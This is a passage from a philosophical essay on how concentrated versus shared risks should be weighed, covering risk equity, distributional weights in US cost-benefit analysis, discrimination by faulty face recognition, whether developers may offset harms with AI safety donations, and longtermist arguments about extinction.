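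3. If more equal risks are always better, the last bracket must therefore be positive, so *u*(0) + *u*(2) is greater than 2*u*(1).
4. An even chance of two deaths or none is then better than one certain death. Someone averse to catastrophes has the opposite preference.

The same reasoning applies to any pair in a larger group. Anyone who accepts Keeney's assumptions and always prefers more equal risks must prefer C to B, although C is the only case in which a tenth of the possible futures contain no survivors.

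The result depends on two strong assumptions: that the risks we equalize are independent, and that the value of an outcome depends only on the number of deaths. In a fourth case, D, a lottery picks exactly one of the ten to die. Everyone has a 10 percent risk, as in B and C, but the variance in the number of deaths is 0, as in A. Keeney's kind of function can't rank D above A, because one person dies in both, yet D seems fairer. Someone who has to choose between A and independent risks still faces the conflict, but risks can be equal without a chance of mass death, as they are in D.

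In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton and colleagues compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of *N* with independent risks of 1/*N* for everybody. Most respondents showed aversion to catastrophes, meaning they preferred the single certain death. But if everyone is equally likely to be the victim, the first option is a lottery like D. Each person's risk is then the same in both options, so the respondents could avoid the chance of a larger disaster without accepting unequal risks.

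Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguished the equity of the process that exposes people to risk from the equity of the resulting deaths. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, studied six conditions of equity for a society of two people and found that only certain subsets of them could be combined. *Ex Ante Equity in Public Risk* suggests that a definition of fair risks should account for historical inequity. A neighborhood that has long lived with dangerous factories would then have a stronger complaint against the next one, even if the new risk to its residents is no higher than anyone else's.

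### Equality of outcomes

The economist Marc Fleurbaey evaluates risky choices by how equal the final outcomes are. In *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010), he first finds, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it. He then averages these levels, weighted by probability. Suppose survivors are at level 100, people who die are at 0, and we find the equivalent level by averaging the square roots of everyone's levels and squaring the result. In A, the average square root is 9, so the equivalent level is 81. In C, there is a 90 percent chance that the equivalent level is 100 and a 10 percent chance that it is 0, so the average is 90.

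The table compares this method with two forms of prioritarianism. One, which Adler favors, applies the square root to each person's final well-being. The other applies it to each person's expected well-being before anyone knows who will die.

| | A: one known person | B: independent risks | C: all or nobody | D: lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest individual risk | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Variance in deaths | 0 | 0.9 | 9 | 0 |
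| Prioritarian sum, final well-being | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Prioritarian sum, expected well-being | 90 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Fleurbaey's average | 81 | 81.9 | 90 | 81 |

Fleurbaey's method ranks C first because the ten people share the same fate whatever happens. Adler's version ranks all four cases equally. Neither supports the universality premise, that a harm that reaches everyone weighs more than the sum of the harms to each person. When the expected number of deaths is the same, Fleurbaey's method even ranks a harm that everyone shares as less bad.

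Alex Voorhoeve, who also devised the best-known version of partial aggregation, argued with Fleurbaey in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (2012) that an egalitarian needs to care about unequal prospects as well as unequal outcomes. A person may accept the risk of a bad future in exchange for a chance of a good one. If the good future would go to someone else, the person who ends up badly off never had that chance. Concern for prospects explains why D seems fairer than A, a difference that Fleurbaey's averages do not show. C still does best because both prospects and outcomes are equal.

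Many people will find it hard to believe that a chance of everyone dying is better than a lottery that kills one. They can accept that C is more equal but still think it is worse, for example because nobody would be left to care for the dead workers' children. With larger numbers, C could also destroy whole communities. Equality would then be one consideration among several, and not always the most important.

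Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve make another argument that bears on present AI harms in *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013). Suppose a police force adopts software that slightly improves everyone's prospects by preventing crime, but will certainly send a few innocent people to jail. If we knew their names, we might reject the software because it would leave them so much worse off. If we would reject it whoever the victims turned out to be, we should reject it now. This argument gives weight to victims nobody can identify yet. It applies less easily to C, because full information would not always lead to the same choice. We would avoid C if we knew that everyone was going to die, but would have no reason to avoid it if we knew that everyone would live.

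### Separate limits for individuals and for large accidents

Safety regulators often deal with both concerns by setting two limits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggested that an industrial activity should not expose any member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year. It also treated an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance was more than one in 5,000 a year. It regarded individual risks below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the one in 10,000 limit, companies must reduce the risk unless doing so would cost grossly more than it is worth.

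The second limit is much stricter in terms of expected deaths. If 1,000 neighbors of a plant each ran an independent risk of one in 10,000 a year, the expected number of deaths would be 0.1 a year, compared with only 0.01 for a one-in-5,000 chance of 50 deaths. Dutch authorities used a guideline for hazardous plants that was stricter still for larger accidents. It limited the chance of an accident with at least 10 deaths to one in 100,000 a year and the chance of one with at least 100 deaths to one in 10 million, so ten times the deaths required a chance 100 times as small.

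A regulator can avoid Keeney's conflict by using two limits, because it doesn't have to derive both from a single value for each number of deaths. The individual limit protects someone in the position of the known victim in A, however few people share the risk. The limit on large accidents guards against C. But such limits only rule out the worst cases, and a government can't use them to decide which of two tolerable risks to reduce first.

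The risk of an AI catastrophe could exceed the individual limit even without any special concern about large accidents. In 2022, the median AI expert forecast a 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is about one in 2,600 a year for each person, almost four times the British limit for the public. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent comes to about one in 20,000 a year, which is below the limit but far above one in a million. These forecasts are much less reliable than an engineer's estimate for a chemical plant, and Britain wrote its limits for industrial hazards, but the forecasts show that a risk that everyone shares can also be too high for each individual.

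When harms are concentrated, a limit on individual risk is useful only if it applies to the people most at risk. A Black American's one in six million chance of a known wrongful arrest is an average that includes people whose photographs police never search. To protect the most exposed people, a regulator would need the rate among those whose photographs are in police databases, preferably in the cities where officers run the most searches.

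### Weights in US cost-benefit analysis

US agencies also have to decide whether a cost to a poor person counts for more than the same cost to a rich one. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget, they add up costs and benefits in dollars, with no extra weight for the poor. *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines*, from Equitable Growth, a think tank that studies inequality, says the circular also tells agencies to describe separately how costs and benefits fall on groups of particular concern, but that agencies rarely do so meaningfully.

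In November 2023 the budget office issued a new version that allowed agencies to use distributional weights. The weight for a group was

(group's median income / US median income)<sup>−1.4</sup>.

A dollar lost by someone on half the median income would count as about $2.64, and a dollar lost by someone on twice the median as about 38 cents. A dollar lost by the worker who earns $20,000 would count about 25 times as much as one lost by the worker who earns $200,000, rather than ten times. This would more than correct the bias of willingness to pay, since the lower-paid worker's injury would count about two and a half times as much as the higher-paid worker's.

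These weights reflect how much good a dollar does, so they are not yet prioritarian. A prioritarian would use them to estimate each person's well-being and then give extra weight to losses among the badly off. The weights depend on income, not race, so two people with the same income get the same weight.

*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) explains that the weights were optional. Agencies still had to publish unweighted estimates, and could not treat weighted estimates as primary if the weighted ones were less informative. Cordes, who had reviewed the draft for the government, objected in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that a weighted total mixes up whether a rule is efficient with whether it is fair. He would rather show who gains and who loses and leave the weighting to elected politicians. His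 approach is more transparent, but adding up unweighted dollars is also a value judgment, because it treats a dollar as equally important to everyone.

Another worry is that the weights become very large at very low incomes. At a twentieth of the median income, the formula gives a weight of about 66, so a small cost to a few very poor people could outweigh large benefits to everyone else. Equitable Growth (2025), which supports weighting, discusses this problem as the "tyranny of the poor".

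The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024. On 31 January 2025, in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump told the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. The office did so in February, and Cordes confirmed a year later that the 2003 circular is back in use. Leiserson points out in *Reforming regulation* that in the required analysis, the gain and the loss from a transfer between groups still cancel out. A rule that shifted $1 million in losses from poor job applicants to rich ones would therefore have a net benefit of zero.

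## Discrimination, and the duties of those who cause harm

If we give priority to the worse off or want risk shared fairly, a concentrated harm counts for more only when its victims are badly off or face an unusually high risk. Concentration could matter for two other reasons. Harm that falls on a disadvantaged group may be discrimination, which many people consider a wrong in addition to each victim's loss. And whoever is deciding what to do may have caused the harm, which usually gives them a stronger duty than a bystander has.

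### A thousand wrongful arrests

Suppose police in a country of 100 million people use face recognition software that causes 1,000 wrongful arrests a year. Each victim spends a month in jail, and all were equally well off beforehand. The software's errors could follow one of three patterns.

- Scattered errors: the false matches fall on people at random, so everyone has a one-in-100,000 chance of arrest each year.
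- Ethnic errors: all the victims belong to an ethnic group of one million people whom others have long treated as inferior. Each member's chance is one in 1,000 a year, or about 5 percent over 50 years.
- Ear-shape errors: all the victims have an unusual ear shape. A million people have it, they come from every ethnic group, and nobody thinks of them as a group.

The total is 1,000 months in jail however the errors are distributed. Risk equity counts equally against the ethnic errors and the ear-shape errors, because both expose a million people to 100 times the risk that scattered errors would. So if the ethnic errors are worse than the ear-shape errors, the reason must be the ethnic group's place in society.

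The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a generic definition, on which something discriminates against people if it disadvantages them because of a trait they have, which could include ear shape. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen therefore requires a socially salient trait, meaning one that affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. Other philosophers count only traits that define disadvantaged groups, so on their view errors that all fell on a privileged ethnic group would not be discrimination. Neither restriction depends on how many people have the trait.

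### What makes discrimination wrong

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks discrimination is wrong because it harms individuals. In *Private Discrimination*, he gives this account a prioritarian form that also allows for what people deserve. He also counts the cumulative harm of many small acts that keep a group at the bottom. For him, the 1,000 arrests are equally bad under all three patterns, and the ethnic errors are worse only if they lead to further harm.

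One difficulty is that one person's contribution to a group's disadvantage may be too small to make any difference. This matters less for software, since one developer can supply hundreds of police departments. A harder problem is discrimination that harms nobody. Suppose an employer fires a woman because he dislikes women, she soon finds a better job, and nobody learns of his motive. Most people think he still wronged her. Lippert-Rasmussen can answer that the employer has a bad character but did nothing impermissible. Richard Arneson suggests instead that a general rule against discrimination prevents so much harm that people should follow it even in harmless cases.

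Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), says that the wrong lies in how someone deliberates. To respect people as equals, we have to find out what their interests are and give those interests their proper weight. Someone can fail to do this without believing that the victims are inferior. A police chief who sincerely believes in racial equality still disrespects the ethnic group if he ignores its complaints about the software but would have acted on the same complaints from others. One objection is that motives usually don't determine whether an act is permissible. Rescuing a drowning man, for instance, is permissible even if the rescuer only hopes for a reward. T. M. Scanlon defends this general view but treats discrimination as an exception.

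Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Whether an act demeans someone depends on its social meaning, which comes from history and convention, and on whether the person acting has power over the victim. When police repeatedly jail innocent members of a group that others have long portrayed as criminal, the arrests suggest that its members' liberty counts for little. Arrests of people with unusual ears would not suggest this, because they have no such history. Eidelson doubts that social meaning matters in itself, since a tourist who innocently uses a foreign slur and hurts nobody seems to do no wrong. If he is right, demeaning treatment is wrong only because of the harm it does or the disrespect behind it.

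Sophia Moreau's *Faces of Inequality* (2020) describes three ways of failing to treat people as equals, and AI errors that fall mainly on ethnic minorities could involve all three.

- They could deepen the group's subordination, its lower standing in power, credibility and reputation. Moreau also includes practices that seem neutral but fit the dominant group's needs. Testing the software mostly on majority faces would be an example.
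- They could reduce members' deliberative freedom, the freedom to make decisions without having to treat one's ethnicity as a cost. A man who avoids shops with cameras because of his ethnicity has lost some of it.
- They could deny members basic goods, which are whatever people need in order to be full and equal participants in society. A steady job is one that a month in jail may cost them.

Critics reply that subordination explains the other two. Ethnicity becomes a constant burden on a person's decisions mainly when mistreatment is widespread, and people with unusual ears can lose their jobs without anyone ranking them below others.

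Elizabeth Anderson argued more broadly in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that equality is about how people relate to each other, and that its purpose is to end oppression rather than to even out the effects of luck. Suppose the government paid every victim of the ethnic errors enough that none was worse off overall, while the police went on as before. A count of individual losses might then show nothing wrong, but the country would still have one class of citizens whom the police believe and another who have to prove their innocence, which is an injustice on Anderson's view.

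This extra weight is compatible with impartiality because it depends on how the victims were treated, not on their ethnicity. None of these writers gives a figure for it. If discrimination made an arrest one and a half times as bad, 1,000 arrests from errors linked to ethnicity would be worse than 1,400 from errors unrelated to it, but not as bad as 1,600.

### Errors that involve no attitude

Software has no motives, so whether it can discriminate depends on what it means to treat someone worse "because of a trait". An unnoticed flaw in a face recognition system is not discrimination if the phrase means that somebody took the trait as a reason, but it is indirect discrimination if the phrase means that the trait explains why the victims fared worse. The Dutch model for childcare-benefit fraud used nationality itself as a risk factor, which is direct discrimination even if nobody involved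 disliked foreigners.

The table shows when each account would judge the ethnic errors to be worse than the ear-shape errors.

| Where the wrong lies | Nobody has noticed the pattern | The police know and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to individuals | Only if the arrests cause further harm | Yes, if fear and distrust follow |
| Disrespect | Only if somebody was careless about the group's interests | Yes, if they would have stopped for other victims |
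| Demeaning treatment | Doubtful, since nobody sees a message | Yes |
| Subordination | Yes, if the arrests lower the group's position | Yes |
| Unequal standing | Yes, if officers give members less credence | Yes |

In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) concludes that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain why discrimination is wrong less well in algorithmic cases than in ordinary ones. He calls the prospects for explaining all wrongful discrimination by a single factor "bleak". If several factors matter, discrimination caused by a hidden software flaw may be less wrong than open prejudice but still worse than bad luck.

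The people who build and use software do have attitudes, including indifference. On Eidelson's account, a developer who never checks whether error rates differ between ethnic groups has made too little effort to find out how the product affects people. Once tests show a difference, the developer can no longer plead ignorance, and if it leaves the fault in place, it is deciding that the liberty of the people affected is not worth the cost of a repair.

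### Group members whom police did not arrest

For every person jailed because of the ethnic errors, 999 other members of the group stay free that year. Once the pattern is known, many of them may fear the police and avoid places with cameras. Employers and neighbors may assume that people the police arrest so often must be guilty of something. Victims and witnesses of crime may stop calling the police, which makes the neighborhood less safe even for people who never think about face recognition. These effects can add to disadvantages already concentrated in the group.

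Scattered errors would probably cause much less harm of this sort, because few people worry about a one-in-100,000 chance and the arrests would not stigmatize any particular group. But fear depends on publicity as well as probability, so a news story about scattered arrests could worry people across the country.

The total could be large. A thousand months in jail come to about 83 years. If each of the million members lost one hour a year to worry or detours, the group would lose about 114 years of time annually. An hour of worry is much less bad than an hour in jail, and someone who accepts only partial aggregation may leave it out of the sum. It is harder to justify leaving out the harm to a woman who no longer dares to report her violent husband.

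Some philosophers also hold that discrimination wrongs every member of the targeted group, including those who never experience it themselves. Anyone who holds this view should avoid double counting. If humiliation is already counted as a harm, the demeaning message behind it can't also be counted in full as a separate wrong.

### Developers, regulators and donors

What someone ought to do about the arrests depends not only on how bad they are but also on that person's part in causing them. Unruh (2023), in *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences*, describes a common view that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it, other things being equal. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, defines a constraint more strictly, as forbidding an act of a certain kind even when the act would prevent two or more other people from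 each doing something comparable. If there is a constraint against jailing the innocent, a police chief may not jail one innocent person to stop two other chiefs from each doing the same.

Most people who accept such constraints don't think they are absolute. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* contrasts killing one person for his organs to save three others, which seems wrong, with killing one person to save billions, which seems much less clearly wrong.

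It is also unclear how far a constraint on doing harm extends. Ordinary acts, such as driving to work, have indirect effects for centuries, and some of these will harm people. If we had to give every such harm more weight than the benefits, we might have to do as little as possible. Any solution to this problem is unlikely to excuse the developer of faulty face recognition software, because the wrongful arrests are foreseeable and follow closely from using the product.

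The developer's first duties are therefore to warn the police, repair or withdraw the software, and compensate the victims. These duties come before any general aim of doing the most good. The police share the blame, since they choose to act on a match. They bear more of it if the developer told them that a match alone is no basis for an arrest, and less if it advertised the software as reliable. In the Delphi study of AI risks, experts likewise gave developers and governments the most responsibility.

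A regulator mostly prevents harm that others do, so it has to choose which dangers to address. But requiring a repair costs the regulator little, because the developer pays for it, and a rule against selling untested software needn't take much money from work on catastrophes. Where the police are part of the same government, the state is also doing harm itself and has the same reasons to stop as a developer. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the standard case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. A government could accept that argument and still owe its citizens protection from its own police.

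A donor who had no part in the arrests wrongs nobody by funding research on AI catastrophes instead of a legal defense fund. The duty not to discriminate belongs to the developer and the police, and the donor doesn't break it by helping someone else. The donor may still count discrimination as an additional reason to help its victims. But a donor who made a fortune selling the software first owes something to the people it harmed.

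### Whether a developer may offset the harm

Suppose correcting the software would cost the developer $10 million, and the arrests would otherwise continue for another year. The developer proposes to leave the fault alone and give the $10 million to research on preventing an AI catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, suggest that $1 billion of careful spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. At that rate, $10 million would have a one-in-10-million chance. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the donation would save 800 lives in expectation, while correcting the software would prevent 1,000 months in jail.

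If we simply add up the losses, the developer should make the donation. The proposal resembles a carbon offset, in which a company pays to remove as much carbon dioxide as it emits, but a prompt offset leaves the atmosphere as it would have been, so ideally nobody suffers from the emission. The donation releases nobody from jail, so the proposal still harms some people while giving others a tiny benefit, and it will almost certainly save no lives.

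The pattern of errors affects whether the developer could justify the exchange to each person. Suppose a month in jail is as bad as losing three months of life, and everyone has 40 years left to live. The table gives, in minutes of life, each person's expected loss from another year of errors and expected gain from the research.

| | Expected loss from the errors | Expected gain from the research |
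|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with scattered errors | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Member of the ethnic group, with ethnic errors | 131 | 2.1 |
| Anyone else, with ethnic errors | 0 | 2.1 |

If the errors are scattered across the population, the exchange improves everyone's prospects, so the developer could say that each person would have had reason to accept it. But if they fall on one ethnic group, a million people each lose more than two hours and gain about two minutes, while 99 million others gain two minutes and lose nothing. The developer would then be sacrificing a disadvantaged group's liberty to make everyone safer.

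Even with scattered errors, everyone would be better off still if the developer both repaired the software and made the donation. Donating instead of repairing makes sense only if the developer cannot afford both, and a company with $10 million to give away can afford the repair. If an AI company needs the income from its products to pay for safety research, that could be a reason to keep selling them, but not to leave a known fault in them.

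Offsetting also lets the developer judge its own case, because nobody can check whether the chance of averting a catastrophe is one in 10 million or one in 10 billion. A developer that assumed a higher chance could excuse more arrests. A donation is more defensible when the developer also repairs the harm it causes. Every face recognition system makes errors, but a developer that has done what it reasonably can to reduce them, and has compensated the remaining victims, may spend the rest of its charitable budget on catastrophic risk.

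### The stakes argument

The stakes of preventing a catastrophe might be high enough to override ordinary duties. The first version of Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, from 2019, argued that when the stakes are very high, constraints and prerogatives "tend to be outweighed", so that we ought simply to do whatever is best. A prerogative allows people to give their own interests more weight than impartiality would permit.

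Their 2021 version is narrower.

1. If the stakes are very high, no serious constraints apply, and the prerogatives are comparatively minor, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. In the most important decisions people face today, all of this is true.
3. So in those decisions, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the best options in these decisions are the best for the far future. Together with step 3, this means we ought to choose options that are close to the best for the far future.

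They support the first premise with examples from war. A Briton in the Second World War might have had to live apart from his family and risk his life, which nobody could normally demand of him. They also mention Immanuel Kant's claim that we may not lie even to save a friend's life, which most people reject because it ignores how much is at stake.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen objects with an example called the Transmitter Room, in which freeing Jones from painful shocks would interrupt a World Cup match. He argues that the total enjoyment can be as great as we like if there are enough viewers, but we still ought to free Jones, or at least may do so. Mogensen was criticizing the 2019 version, but the example also seems to count against the first premise of the newer one, since leaving Jones there violates no obvious constraint and freeing him requires no sacrifice from the rescuers.

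Someone could reply that freeing Jones is the better outcome. Mogensen answers with a series of ever milder harms to ever more people, like the one that produces circular rankings under partial aggregation. If "better than" is transitive, enough annoyance is worse than Jones's pain. But "ought to be chosen over" may not be transitive, so we can still have a duty to free him.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also excuse some soldiers, voters and protesters who are obliged to act, since each of them gives any other person only a tiny expected benefit. They concede in a note that none of these people has to give up a chance to save many identified lives in order to act. Heikkinen's example has the opposite verdict. A donor named Lisa can save one life now or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over hundreds of years. On views that restrict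 aggregation, she should save the life, however well the foundation does.

Charlotte Unruh also rejects the first premise, because she thinks the duty to help others is inherently limited. People should help often enough, but they have no general duty to do what is best, even when it would take little effort or sacrifice. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies that if pressing a button would send a robot to rescue a drowning stranger, it would be indecent not to press it just because one's chosen cause is music. Some people might think it permissible to press another button that would help the arts instead, but not if the first button would prevent a genocide. This reply is strong when the benefits are certain, but less persuasive when the button will almost certainly do nothing.

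The second premise depends on how much is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that with very pessimistic assumptions, including a 0.001 percent risk of an AI catastrophe, $100 spent on AI safety would save only 0.001 lives, fewer than the same amount spent on mosquito nets would save. They call those assumptions unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational Moral Inequality and the Long-Term Future*, argues that because we can expect people to exist in the distant future, they already have rights against us, though weaker ones than people alive now have. He considers protecting them a key priority, but not always the most important one.

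### What high stakes would permit

The argument applies best to donors. No constraint prevents them from giving to one cause rather than another, and when the amount is already fixed, the choice requires little sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill name the choice of where to give as one of the clearest cases. If both premises are true, and work on catastrophic risk offers far more expected good than helping victims of wrongful arrest, donors ought to choose it. The same applies to a government dividing a research budget.

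If the duty not to cause wrongful imprisonment is a serious constraint, the 2021 argument does not justify the developer in leaving its software unrepaired. Greaves and MacAskill don't say exactly which constraints are serious. They mention that torture might always be forbidden, and causing months of wrongful imprisonment through a known fault is much closer to torture than to an ordinary lie. When they discuss whether longtermism could justify atrocities, they add that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of good without violating a serious constraint. Here the developer could correct the software and find the research money elsewhere.

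The 2019 version could go further, since it would let high stakes outweigh constraints as well. Even then, the stakes of a decision are only the difference it makes. A developer that delays a $10 million repair can't use the survival of humanity as its excuse, because its donation would change the chance of survival by one in 10 million. The developer would have a much better excuse if police were using the same software to find someone about to release a deadly virus, and switching it off for repairs would let him escape. Many people who believe in constraints would then let the police keep it running until they caught him, but would still expect the developer to repair it afterward and compensate anyone the police had wrongly arrested.

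## Why human extinction might count for more than the deaths it causes

The universality premise holds that a harm that reaches everyone weighs more than the sum of the harms to each person. Its best support comes from human extinction, which many people consider worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time. But extinction would also end human history, and that loss might explain the extra weight even if it doesn't matter that the disaster hits every group.

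### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

The number of deaths can't justify Parfit's view. With 8.2 billion people alive, the smaller war would kill about 8.12 billion and the larger one only 82 million more. So if we count only deaths, the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. For Parfit to be right, extinction would have to prevent about eight billion more future lives than the smaller war, if a future life counts as much as a present one. That isn't many, since the 82 million survivors would be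 roughly as numerous as humanity was 3,000 years ago, and more than 60 billion people have been born since then.

Parfit pointed out that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that period were a day, 5,000 years of civilization would take up less than half a second. He thought two very different groups would agree with him for this reason. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would regret the loss of what he called "ideal goods", namely the sciences, the arts and progress toward a just world. The greatest achievements of these kinds would probably come in future centuries. McMahan (1986) likewise objected that people who debated nuclear deterrence by asking whether it was better to be "red or dead" ignored future generations.

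Neither of Parfit's reasons depends on how many groups a disaster hits. Reaching everyone matters only because it leaves nobody to carry on. As *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out, civilization continues because people die at different times. Everyone alive today will die anyway, but most will first pass something on to people who outlive them.

### What a lost life is worth

How bad it is to lose future lives depends on how we compare outcomes with different numbers of people, which is the subject of population ethics. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so an extra person with well-being *w* adds *w* to the outcome's value. On a critical-level view, the extra person adds *w* − *c*, where *c* is the level of well-being a life must exceed to make the outcome better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone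 who exists or will exist anyway, so the absence of an extra person is no loss.

Many people also accept an asymmetry. They think we have no reason to create a person just because they would be happy, but do have a reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable. The table shows what one extra life adds on each view if the critical level is 20.

| View | Happy life (50) | Modest life (15) | Miserable life (−10) |
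|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +50 | +15 | −10 |
| Critical-level | +30 | −5 | −30 |
| Person-affecting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person-affecting, with the asymmetry | 0 | 0 | −10 |

If most future lives would be happy, extinction is an enormous loss on the total and critical-level views. If they would be only modestly happy, extinction is still a loss on the total view, but on the critical-level view those lives would make the world worse. Thornley notes in *Summary* that on a person-affecting view, the lack of future lives would not be such a loss. Extinction would then be bad mainly for the people it killed, and Parfit's ranking of the two differences would be wrong.

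*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) suggests measuring this disagreement by the greatest loss of welfare the current generation should accept to avoid an existential catastrophe. On a strict person-affecting view, people alive now shouldn't accept any net loss for the sake of people who might never exist. On the total view, almost any loss would be worth accepting if the future would be long and happy.

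All of these views have serious problems. On the total view, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, 501 people at level 1 have more total well-being than ten people at level 50. A critical level of 20 avoids this, because each life at level 1 counts as −19. But seven modest lives at level 15 then count as −35 in total, while one miserable life at level −10 counts as −30. On this view, it is therefore better to create the one miserable person than seven people who would be glad to be alive.

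Person-affecting views face what Parfit called the non-identity problem. A policy that uses up natural resources also affects which couples meet and when they have children. After a few centuries, everyone alive may owe their existence to the policy, so it isn't worse for any of them, even if they are very poor. Most people still think something is wrong with such a policy. Parfit admitted that he hadn't found a theory that solved this and related problems. He thought that officials deciding on nuclear energy would be more likely to choose well if they falsely believed that a risky policy was against the interests of the people it would later kill.

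The asymmetry can even count against human survival. If happy lives add nothing and miserable ones make things worse, then, setting aside the effects on people alive now, a future with any miserable people in it is worse than one with no people. Defenders of the asymmetry can answer that happy lives may offset miserable ones without giving us a reason to create happy lives. Survival would then no longer count as bad, but the loss of future lives still wouldn't make extinction especially bad.

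Someone who doubts that we should create happy people can still value humanity itself. Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante approach to claims, argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity's existence is valuable for its own sake. His argument is closer to Parfit's second reason than to his first, and it depends much less on the size of the future population.

### Counting lives with and without future people

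Suppose governments could cut the risk that everyone will die in an AI disaster this century by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive now, that would save 0.001 × 8.2 billion, or 8.2 million lives in expectation. This figure is a sum of equal claims, so it doesn't depend on longtermism or the universality premise.

Counting future people makes the number far larger. In one of the more cautious scenarios in the 2021 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, humanity stays on Earth for another 10,000 centuries, roughly as long as a mammal species might be expected to last, with ten billion lives per century. That makes 100 trillion future lives. The same cut in risk would then save an expected 100 billion lives, about 12,000 times the figure for people alive today.

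Greaves and MacAskill have greatly raised their estimate of the number of future people. The 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* assumed at least 10<sup>15</sup>, based on a 1 percent chance that civilization lasts a billion years. By 2021, according to Thornley, they considered any reasonable estimate to be at least 10<sup>24</sup>, because humans might settle space or create conscious digital minds. The 2021 version gives 10<sup>36</sup> lives if biological humans fill the Milky Way and 10<sup>45</sup> if digital minds do. Even a 0.01 percent chance of the first scenario adds 10<sup>32</sup> lives to the expected total, so the estimate depends almost entirely on scenarios that may be very unlikely.

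These sums give future people full weight. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend this in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* by arguing that how much something matters does not depend on when it happens. The main alternative is to discount future well-being by a fixed percentage each year. Parfit objected that at 5 percent, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. By my calculation the figure at 400 years is about 300 million, and it would take about 425 years to reach a billion, but the conclusion is almost as absurd with the smaller number.

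He accepted that we should give less weight to effects that are less likely to occur. A discount for time is a poor substitute, though, because the chance that a prediction is false doesn't grow by a fixed percentage every year.

### Thorstad's three corrections

The most detailed criticism of these sums is Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Thorstad assumes the total view for the sake of argument and still finds that the usual estimates are many orders of magnitude too high.

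His first correction concerns the period over which we reduce the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> more lives over a billion years, and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. This works only for cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in that billion years. If the risk in each century is *r*, humanity survives *N* centuries with probability

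(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving ten million centuries, the extinction risk per century, *r*, must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, so Bostrom's tiny cut may require a risk about 100,000 times lower in every century. People alive now may be able to reduce the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the risk in later ones.

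Thorstad also allows for background risk, the danger that remains after we have dealt with one threat. If *v* people live in each century and the risk is always *r*, the expected number of people after this century, provided we survive it, is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … ≈ *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

With ten billion people and a 20 percent risk of extinction each century, that comes to 40 billion, while MacAskill's estimate for a similar population is 5 × 10<sup>16</sup>. So the more dangerous we think the future is, the less we gain by surviving this century. Arguing that every century is very dangerous weakens the case for the importance of extinction risk, even when the argument is meant to strengthen it.

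Assumptions about future risk can reverse conclusions about which programs are most cost-effective. A model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimates that a $250 billion program that cuts biological extinction risk by 1 percent would save a year of life for $18 to $50, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. Thorstad puts the program's cost per year of life at $7,100 to $20,000 if the background risk is 20 percent a century, and at $35,000 to $100,000 if the program also reduces risk only in this century.

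Thorstad's third correction is that far fewer people may live on a planet than it could support. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and fertility rates in most developed countries have been below replacement for decades. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

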